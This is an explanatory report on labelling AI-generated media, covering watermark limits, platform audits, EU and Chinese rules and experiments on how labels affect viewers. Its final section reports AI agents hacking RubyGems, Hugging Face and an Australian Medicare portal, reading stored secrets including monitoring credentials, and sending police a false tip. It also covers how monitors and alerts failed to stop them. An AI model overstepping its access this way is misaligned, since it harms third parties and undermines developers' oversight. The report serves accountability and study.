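When the distance d between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68, and when it is 0.5, none can score above 0.875. This limit most affects detectors that look for a machine-like style in unmarked text, because d shrinks as models learn to write more like people. OpenAI withdrew one such detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. A watermark is designed to increase d, but editing the text can reduce it again.

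### The September 2026 audit

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked how often viewers see the label on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026, they searched each network for 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", covered subjects on which a convincing fake could harm the public. The other five, such as "aigenerated", were about AI itself. Removing duplicates and unsuitable posts left 10,722 posts.

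They examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand, 400 found with the risky keywords and 100 with the AI keywords, and at least two researchers judged each post. They counted a post as a deepfake if it met the European Commission's July 2026 definition, and found 75 deepfakes. Of the 43 in the risky group, 14 (33%) carried one of the network's AI labels. Labels were generally much more common in the AI group, perhaps because someone who adds the hashtag "aigenerated" isn't trying to deceive anyone.

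With only 43 cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%. The researchers also required clear visual signs before they called something fake, so they probably missed the most convincing deepfakes. In five cases, a network had labelled a post in which the researchers found no clear signs.

The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, because a few had far more views than the rest. The networks' recommendation systems had selected these posts, so a typical deepfake probably reaches far fewer people.

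Some labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. On YouTube the figure was 18%.

In a second test, on 21 September, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 deepfake images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to every network that accepted the format. After 24 hours, the networks had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Two of the files, from the company Luma, had no machine-readable mark. Excluding those files, the networks labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), so missing marks explain little of the failure to label. Every network recognised the files from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the files from OpenAI, although these carried C2PA metadata, which both networks say they check.

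The researchers then downloaded their posts where they could. The networks had stripped most of the original marks, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools detect had survived. Only TikTok consistently added a new mark to record its own label. A user who saves a labelled video from another network and posts it elsewhere may therefore upload a file that lacks the metadata needed to trigger a label. The Washington Post had earlier found that no network it tested kept a video's C2PA data, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database.

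The audit can't show whether the AI Act's marking duty works, because tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It is more useful as a baseline. Repeating the uploads in 2027 with the same tools and settings would give a first idea of the law's effect, although networks also change for other reasons. For example, YouTube introduced its own new detection system in May 2026, and the share of labelled posts among its newest uploads then rose sharply.

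### Earlier audits

In its first audit, in autumn 2025, the news site Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five networks, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 new items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every network except Instagram had improved.

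| Network | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026, all tools | Rijsbosch and colleagues, only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) | 5 of 5 |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) | 3 of 5 |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) | 1 of 2 |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) | 4 of 5 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested | not tested |
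| Pinterest | 67% | not tested | not tested |

Instagram's improvement is probably real. If it still labelled only 14% of such content, it would have been very unlikely to label all five files by chance. The numbers for TikTok and YouTube are too small to conclude much from. Indicator also found that the result depended on how the file was made and which device uploaded it, so a researcher with a different phone might get a different score.

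Some AI-generated images go unlabelled partly because companies record the same information in different places. Meta AI records that an image is AI-made in a metadata field designed by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, whereas OpenAI and Google use C2PA. In Indicator's audit, Instagram recognised some of Meta's images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, so the IPTC concluded that those three don't read its field. This should be fairly easy to fix, since the mark is already in the file.

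Audits of ordinary posts are even harder to compare. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content it saw on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram. But it looked at AI content of every kind, while the 33% found by Rijsbosch and colleagues covers only deepfakes on risky subjects. AI Forensics also counted AI hashtags in captions as labels, which Rijsbosch and colleagues did not. Searching for AI hashtags will also usually produce a higher labelling rate than searching for "war", even on the same network.

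In August 2025, AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that used AI to post automatically, and found that creators had labelled 30% of their posts while TikTok had labelled only 1%. A year later, creators had added 37% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok, so most now came from TikTok itself. Automatic labels matter more against deception, because people who want to deceive viewers won't label their own posts.

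### The European code in practice

About 190 organisations had signed the EU's Code of Practice by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission lists 95 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 to the section on visible labels, including Lufthansa and Bulgari. Some signed both. About half of the signatories are small or recent companies. xAI, which makes Grok, and the image generator Midjourney are not on the marking list.

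The code commits signatories to offering a detector, and a California law that took effect on 2 August requires one from AI providers with at least a million users. Later that month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 large providers. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator, although a company's own marked images should be the easiest for its detector to recognise. The test came within weeks of the deadline, so some of the missing tools may have been late.

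For text, the code lets companies restrict who may use the detector if unreliable results could mislead people. They must still give useful access, particularly to verified experts with a legitimate need. Restricting access should prevent some false accusations, but it also makes it harder for an ordinary person to contest one.

The networks' official reports provide little information about labelling. The Digital Services Act requires networks to report their moderation decisions to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) counted about 153 million reports on "synthetic media" up to April 2026. About 130 million recorded a removal, 19 million a demotion (making a post less visible), and only 1.4 million a label. The roughly 1% of reports that recorded a label can't be taken as the share of synthetic content that networks label, because Facebook and Instagram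 filed nearly all the reports, a report doesn't show that the network acted because the content was synthetic, and networks may add many labels without reporting them.

### Compliance in China

Because China's rules also bind networks, they should provide the best evidence on compulsory labelling. In September 2026, a year after the rules took effect, Beijing's internet regulator said that 68 large companies in the city had adopted both visible and embedded labels. According to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026), the regulator counted 597 billion items labelled when AI tools generated them and more than 800 million labelled when networks distributed them.

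These numbers show that companies have built labelling into their products on a very large scale. The regulator did not report how many items should have had a label, so a compliance rate can't be calculated from the data. The gap between the two figures isn't evidence that labelling failed, since people never post most of what a chatbot writes for them.

Other official statements suggest that many posts went unlabelled. In March 2026 the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, complained that inconsistent standards had let AI-generated and staged content circulate without labels. Six large networks then added labels to about 600,000 existing videos, China Daily (2026) reported. The next month regulators punished three platforms for labelling violations, with penalties including warnings and orders to correct the problem, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms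 punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a larger campaign had removed 5.61 million items by September, but the campaign also covered impersonation, false information and sexual content, so the total doesn't show how many items were removed over labelling.

The most detailed independent account is Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026). In early June, nine months after the rules took effect, Qian found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, though her check was informal and did not measure how often labels were missing. She also describes how commercial interests shape compliance. The rules let a user ask for content without a visible label if the company keeps a record and leaves the metadata in place. ByteDance's image and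 video generator Dreamina uses this exception to offer paying customers output without a visible label, while free users get a visible watermark. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 leaves out visible watermarks by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

Chinese networks must also look for AI content that has lost its mark, and they sometimes flag human-made work by mistake. Artists have had their own drawings flagged as possibly AI-made, and some now livestream their work to prove that they drew it. Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day. If nearly all were human-made and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 90,000 posts a day would be falsely labelled. China's rules set no standard for how accurate detection must be.

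European and American networks may face the same problem as they rely more on automatic detection. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found 13 platforms that said they labelled AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal against a wrong label. YouTube has since let creators remove labels that its internal system added, which helps creators whose work was wrongly labelled but also those who want to hide their use of AI.

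### Who checks the marks

No independent party has to verify that a company's watermark works as described. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday could test the public version of SynthID-Text, but not the versions inside Gemini or Claude. Outsiders don't know how strong those watermarks are, whether the companies switch them off for code, or how often the detectors make mistakes. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 43 bills and laws, calls independent assessment critical and suggests that governments could help bring it about.

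Some users feared that Claude's watermark would identify them, which Anthropic denies. The published method adds no information about the user. But a company that gave each customer a different key could find out who had generated a text by checking which key matched, and the text itself would look no different. Only an auditor who could inspect how the company manages its keys could determine whether it was doing this.

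Companies have a legitimate reason to keep watermark keys secret, because anyone with a key could forge the mark. But they could publish the watermark's settings and the detector's error rates without revealing a key. They could also easily release matched samples with and without the watermark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday recommend all of these, along with audits by accredited outsiders and a common test procedure. Outsiders can already check only one of Anthropic's assurances on Claude itself, that the watermark adds no hidden characters. Inspections so far support it, which strengthens the case for these recommendations.

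Error rates may also differ between languages and groups of people. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven major sets of watermark tests and found that six reported no results by language or population group. The seventh tested audio watermarks in 25 languages. After certain kinds of distortion, false alarms were more common for women's voices than for men's, and error rates were unusual for some languages, including Georgian and Esperanto. The review found no published study of the question for images, so its concern about them is based on how the methods work rather than on measured differences.

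The clearest evidence on text concerns people writing in a second language. When students use AI only to correct their grammar, as some teachers allow, it changes more words in essays by non-native English speakers than in those by native speakers. The non-native speakers' essays therefore carry a stronger watermark and are more likely to cross the detector's threshold. The detector correctly identifies AI editing, but it is unfair for a teacher to treat the result as proof of cheating. A separate threshold for each group could even out the error rates, but the teacher would need to know each student's language background.

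AI text can also go undetected because of differences between languages. Language models often split Chinese or Arabic into more tokens than English, which changes the count the test depends on, and translating the text can reduce detection to near chance. Neither the AI Act nor China's labelling rules requires companies to test for such differences. A regulator could start by asking each company how often its detector raises false alarms and how often it misses AI text in every major language the company serves.

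## What labels do to the people who see them

Even a correct label on a deepfake reduces harm only if it changes what viewers think or do. Psychologists have tested this since 2022, mostly in randomised experiments that show the same post to some people with a label and to others without one. So far, labels have modestly lowered belief in both true and false content, and have had less effect on what people support or share.

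### Noticing and understanding the label

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, who each saw one post containing a misleading AI image. The label was a small banner under the picture. Some participants said they missed it at first, even with only one post to look at. People scrolling through a feed probably miss labels more often, especially if the network puts them in a description that takes a click to open.

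Viewers may also see a warning and not accept it. In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, told people in writing that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake. Afterwards, 60% to 82% of those warned said it was fake. When asked why, most pointed to something in the video, such as visual defects, and only a minority mentioned the warning. This is worrying because such defects become rarer as the tools improve.

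People mostly understand the label "AI-generated", but they also draw conclusions it doesn't support. Participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues said such labels helped them understand how a picture was made. They also said the labels helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, which "AI-generated" doesn't tell them. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that readers assumed AI had written the whole text without human supervision.

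A longer label might prevent some of these mistakes. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, more detailed labels did not change how much users engaged with the images. Users found these labels more transparent, but that doesn't mean they judged the content correctly.

### Belief in false and true content

Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels of any kind lowered people's belief in false claims, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the average.) The plain "AI-generated" label in the first experiment lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw that label would believe the claim less than a randomly chosen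 person who didn't see it, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

Those experiments used only misleading posts, so they can't show whether a label helps people tell truth from falsehood. Altay and Gilardi tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling AI images in political news posts also reduced belief in the posts, even when their claims were true.

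Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used the most informative design, in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts each, with equal numbers of true and false claims and equal numbers of AI-made and human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

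Labels slightly helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, as lawmakers would want. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have judged whether a claim was true by whether its image had a label.

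To measure the overall result, the researchers calculated how well people separated true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims someone believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones scores about 0.5, and someone who can't tell them apart scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The decline was small and barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. It is better evidence against the hope that labels make people think harder about everything they see.

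People are sometimes right to believe a true post less when a label tells them its image is AI-generated. Someone who believed a flood had happened only because of an AI image should become less confident, since the image is no evidence of the flood. This reasoning doesn't apply to the headlines that Altay and Gilardi tested, which didn't rely on a picture as proof. Similarly, a charity that uses AI to illustrate an accurate health warning could lose readers' trust for no good reason.

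Lin and Zhang tested AI disclosures on science posts with 433 people and found that the disclosures made correct information less credible. According to The Debrief, the disclosures could also make misinformation more credible. The other experiments did not find this second effect, so that result needs repeating before anyone bases a rule on it.

Many of these experiments recruited people who sign up for paid surveys, and they may respond differently from the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* used a probability sample of British adults instead, so its finding that labels lower perceived accuracy probably isn't limited to people who volunteer for surveys.

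### Influence after a warning

A person can rate a message as less accurate and still be influenced by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured influence by asking 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy before and after they read an argument for it. The four policies included paying college athletes and importing drugs. An AI wrote every argument, but the researchers told some readers it came from an expert AI, told others it came from a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

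The arguments raised readers' support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Among readers told that an AI wrote the arguments, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose by almost the same amount as that of readers who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96, which suggests the label removed at most about 18% of the persuasive effect.

That may be a reasonable response, because a good argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The experiment shows that labels are a poor defence against mass-produced political argument. It can't show what labels do when the text is a lie, because the researchers corrected any factual errors. They also chose topics on which few people have firm views, to make persuasion easy to detect.

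Clark and Lewandowsky tested more deceptive material. In two of their experiments, people watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting that he took a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The table gives the share of viewers in the last two experiments who concluded from the video that the person was guilty.

| What people watched | Bribe confession | Vegan's confession |
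|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% (32 of 37) | 87.5% (49 of 56) |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% (25 of 40) | not tested |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video is fake | 47.1% (16 of 34) | 56.0% (28 of 50) |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% (35 of 39) | 83.3% (50 of 60) |
| Real video, after a false warning that it is fake | 65.8% (25 of 38) | 78.9% (45 of 57) |
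| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% (5 of 48) | not tested |

The specific warning removed about half of the bribe video's influence, if the 10.4% in the last row is the share who would have thought Carter guilty without the video. That is a large effect for one sentence of text, but nearly half of the warned viewers still relied on the fake confession. In each experiment, 45% to 54% of the people who had received a warning and agreed that the video was fake also relied on it.

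The fictional setting offers another explanation for this. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to decide what was true within a story. Some may have treated the deepfake like a film, where viewers can conclude that a character is guilty while knowing the story is invented. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two groups of 1,250 British people and a different story, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Warned viewers thought him less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had never seen the video. Even when a voiceover also described the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, the video kept about half of its influence. But viewers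 were told only that the content was "likely to be false", so a little remaining suspicion was arguably sensible. The setting was again fictional, so the larger samples don't settle the objection about stories.

Deepfakes seem to damage even politicians whom viewers already know. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for their targets, even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake. Fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

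False warnings also do harm. In the bribe experiment, wrongly flagging the real confession reduced the share of viewers who held it against Carter by 24 percentage points. A corrupt official could therefore benefit from a faulty detector, or from claiming that genuine footage is AI-made. The general warning also made people less willing to rely on the real video and no better at recognising the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings.

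### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling some fakes may also lead viewers to assume that pictures without a label are real. Pennycook and co-authors first found this effect in 2020, with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines, and called it the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, a warning lowered belief in a false headline by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in headlines without a warning rose by 0.011. In a second experiment, adding a "verified" label to true headlines removed this effect.

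Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested AI labels in the same way on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw six real photographs and six AI images, and in two of the three groups half of the AI images were labelled. An "AI-generated" label reduced an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091 on the same kind of scale, while unlabelled images gained 0.019. In the larger experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

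Whether this matters depends on how many fakes get a label. If networks label a share q of them, a rough estimate of the average change in how authentic fakes seem is

−0.091q + 0.019(1 − q)

| Share of fakes with a label | Average change in perceived authenticity of all fakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.008 |
| 17% | about 0 |
| 33% | −0.017 |
| 61% | −0.048 |
| 100% | −0.091 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues found a labelling rate of 33% for deepfakes on risky subjects. At that rate, labelling still does more good than harm on average, but it delivers only about a fifth of the benefit of labelling everything. Below about 17%, it would do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that the gain for unlabelled images is the same at every labelling rate, which nobody has tested. It also treats all fakes alike, although the unlabelled ones may be the most dangerous.

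The estimate may be too pessimistic. When Pawelczyk and colleagues looked at real photographs and unlabelled fakes separately, the gain was 0.024 for the photographs and an insignificant 0.011 for the fakes. Trusting real photographs more is good, so part of this side effect may be a benefit, but the study was too small to settle this.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when labels were in use, people became more likely to believe false claims accompanied by real photographs. Better detection can't solve this problem. A genuine picture of an old explosion with a false caption about a current war should have no AI label, and the lack of a label may make the caption more convincing.

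### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

A label can say how content was made or warn that it may mislead. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the label "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "false" by 0.23, compared with 0.14 for "AI-generated". In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

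The wording mattered more for what people said they would do. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether they would share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. The three other labels in the first experiment all made people less willing to share or like it. A rule that requires only the words "AI-generated" may therefore do little to slow the spread of fakes.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of label in Germany. But the smaller text on their "misleading" label also said the media was AI-made, so they compared an AI label with an AI label plus a mild warning.

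The stronger wording is also much harder to apply. Software can add "AI-generated" when it finds a watermark, but someone has to investigate a claim before calling it misleading, and the poster may dispute the result. Most AI content is harmless, so putting a harm warning on all of it would be unfair to creators and would soon teach viewers to ignore the warning. It would be sensible to apply the neutral label automatically and reserve the warning for posts that a fact-checker has examined.

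### Fewer likes for honest creators

In a 2025 Ipsos survey covering 30 countries, 79% of respondents agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. But people may give less attention to the companies and creators who do disclose it.

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), marketing researchers at the University of Southern California, found that TikTok posts with an AI disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Sherlock Communications. Their study combined online experiments with an analysis of 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts, Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports. TikTok didn't assign disclosures at random, so posts that carried one may have differed in other ways, but the experiments pointed in the same direction.

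These results seem to conflict with those of Wittenberg and colleagues, whose "AI-generated" label barely changed what people said they would like or share. The type of content may explain the difference. A viewer who likes a dance video because a person learned the dance may lose interest on finding out that it was AI-generated. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* makes a similar point about posts that depend on authenticity or emotion. People may also be poor at predicting their own behaviour in a survey.

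For a creator whose posts usually get 10,000 likes, disclosure would reduce that by 700 to 800. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that such losses could discourage people from disclosing. None of these studies measured how many creators hid their use of AI for this reason, but ByteDance sells output without a visible label in China, which suggests that some people will pay to avoid one. Unless a disclosure duty is enforced, creators who comply could lose viewers to those who don't. Automatic labelling reduces this problem because a creator can't avoid the label just by keeping quiet.

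Fewer likes can mean the rule is working, as when a label makes people scroll past a fake war video. But the TikTok figures concern ordinary posts, and fraudsters who expect a label to lose them viewers have the strongest reason to remove it.

### Which harms a label can reach

These experiments recorded beliefs, attitudes, stated intentions and, on TikTok, real likes. None measured harm, such as money lost to a fraudster, a skipped vaccine or a vote changed by a fake, so they can't show how often a label would have prevented it. A social network could come closer to measuring harm by showing labels to a random half of its users for a few months, then comparing how often each half reported losing money to a scam or shared posts that fact-checkers later found false.

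Until someone does this, belief is a reasonable substitute only for harms that depend on it.

| Harm | Does it depend on deceiving someone? | What a label could do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented news footage | Yes | Lower belief, if viewers see it |
| Cloned voice asking a parent for money | Yes | Little, because a phone call has nowhere to show it |
| Fake confession by a politician | Partly | Reduce the damage to the politician's reputation |
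| Mass-produced political argument | Not if the argument is accurate | Tell readers who wrote it, with little effect on their views |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | No | Almost nothing for the victim |

The Grok scandal of January 2026 is the clearest example of the last row. Around the new year, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs the women had posted, and Grok replied publicly with the altered pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

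A label would have told viewers little about those images, because Grok's own account posted many of them directly below the request, where anyone reading the thread could see that a machine had made them. The women still had to live with colleagues and strangers seeing the pictures, and some users were plainly trying to humiliate them. A label might help a victim convince an employer that a picture is fake, but the experiments on known deepfakes suggest that it wouldn't remove all doubt.

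xAI first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. In February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce some sexualised images of people who, they told it, had not consented.

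### Removal duties

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is designed for this kind of harm. It makes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent a federal crime, whether real or AI-made. It also requires websites that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. Websites had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the duty did not yet apply during the Grok scandal.

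The Act would have missed many of Grok's pictures anyway, because they showed women in bikinis or underwear and it covers only nudity and sexual conduct. Its definition of an AI forgery also requires that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish the image from a real one, so it doesn't cover crude fakes that humiliate someone without fooling anyone.

Removal also comes late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an image's views come on the first day and half of the remainder on each day after that. If the victim finds the image after one day and the website takes the full two days to remove it, 87.5% of the views have already happened. Removal within 12 hours of the request would cut this to about 65%. In both cases, removal would prevent fewer views if users had saved copies and posted them elsewhere. But it can still help for years, since it may stop the image from appearing in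 searches for the victim's name.

Quick removal also risks deleting lawful material. The Act protects websites that remove material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no formal right to object, so the easiest course for a website is to delete whatever anyone complains about. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that people will use complaints to suppress lawful images, including journalism.

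The EU's July 2026 ban on systems that produce such material without reasonable safeguards applies before an image exists. It puts the burden on the developer, while the American law relies on each victim to find the images and request their removal. The ban won't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home, so victims will still need a way to get images removed. A count of deleted images would be as hard to interpret as a count of incidents, so to judge either law, a regulator would need to know how many people become victims each year and how many views an image gets before it is removed.

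## Who notices serious AI failures first

Some faults get past every test, report and label, and the harm they do depends partly on how soon someone notices. "First" can mean the first person to see that something is wrong, the first to recognise that an AI system caused it, or the first to tell someone who can stop it. These may be different people, and months may pass between these steps.

An attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for programmers, shows how long after a victim notices harm it can take for someone to recognise an AI failure. On 11 May 2026 someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages. The security team was fighting the attack by the next day and paused new registrations. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, three outside researchers, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), later attributed the attack to AI agents running inside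 OpenAI. The detection lag, the time between a failure and someone recognising it as a failure of an AI system, was 123 days.

### Eight failures from 2025 and 2026

| Failure | First to see something wrong | First to recognise the AI system's part | Detection lag | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users (released 25 April 2025) | Some of OpenAI's testers, before release | Users | About 2 days | OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April |
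| ChatGPT discusses suicide with a California teenager (died 11 April 2025) | His parents, after his death | His parents | Months | His parents sued in August; OpenAI added parental controls in September |
| Hackers use Claude for espionage (found in mid-September 2025) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unknown | Anthropic banned the accounts and warned victims |
| Agents attack RubyGems (11 May 2026) | RubyGems, by the next day | Outside researchers, 11 September | 4 months | RubyGems paused registrations |
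| Agent breaks into an Australian health portal (19 June 2026) | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | The Australian government closed the portal |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (11 July 2026) | OpenAI staff saw early signs in May; Hugging Face caught the intrusion | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Up to 5 days, and 9 until OpenAI knew the agents were its own | Hugging Face shut the intruders out; OpenAI stopped the test runs |
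| Anthropic model sends police a false tip (July 2026) | Anthropic, late September | Anthropic | About 2 months | Anthropic told the police on 7 October |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications (May and August 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to 5 months | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October |

The developer had the first sign of trouble in six of the eight cases, and in the suicide case the parents allege that it did too. No regulator was first in any case. The cases were well publicised, not randomly sampled, so little can be inferred from the proportions about AI failures in general. But the cases suggest that developers often hold the evidence for some time before they understand it or act on it.

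### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face breach

In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent accessing the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was.

A clearer warning came in between, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity and responders traced it to agents moving through the company's network. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The alert had reached people who could stop the agents, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Faster detection would not have helped much if the same people had made the same decision.

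Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own software, which uses a language model to separate real threats from the many harmless anomalies in its security records. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack, but the company could not say whose model the system used.

The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A victim without the staff or equipment to do that would have taken longer to recognise that an AI agent was responsible. Developers could reduce this problem by giving verified incident responders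 access to models with fewer filters.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials the investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that the attacker was its own software, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

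OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the software after the incident to catch this kind of behaviour, and a monitor will usually perform well on the case it was tuned to catch. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may matter more. In June, staff were uncertain and let the agents carry on. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

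Sabin reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. There is no sign that they used these to hide anything. But if a developer's logs are the only evidence of a failure, the developer should keep them where its models can't alter them.

### Failures found months later in the logs

After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of what it called "billions" of agent training and evaluation runs. It found that an agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent broke in after it couldn't get the data it was looking for from another agency, and it retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

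Papers tabled in the Australian parliament show where the time went. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| From that record until OpenAI told the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
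| From the email until the agency confirmed the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 88 days, and it already knew for at least 29 of them. It then emailed the news to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a different date for the breach, 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). If he was right, the first stage lasted only 25 days, but the second would be no shorter. Albanese announced an inquiry that would also examine why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

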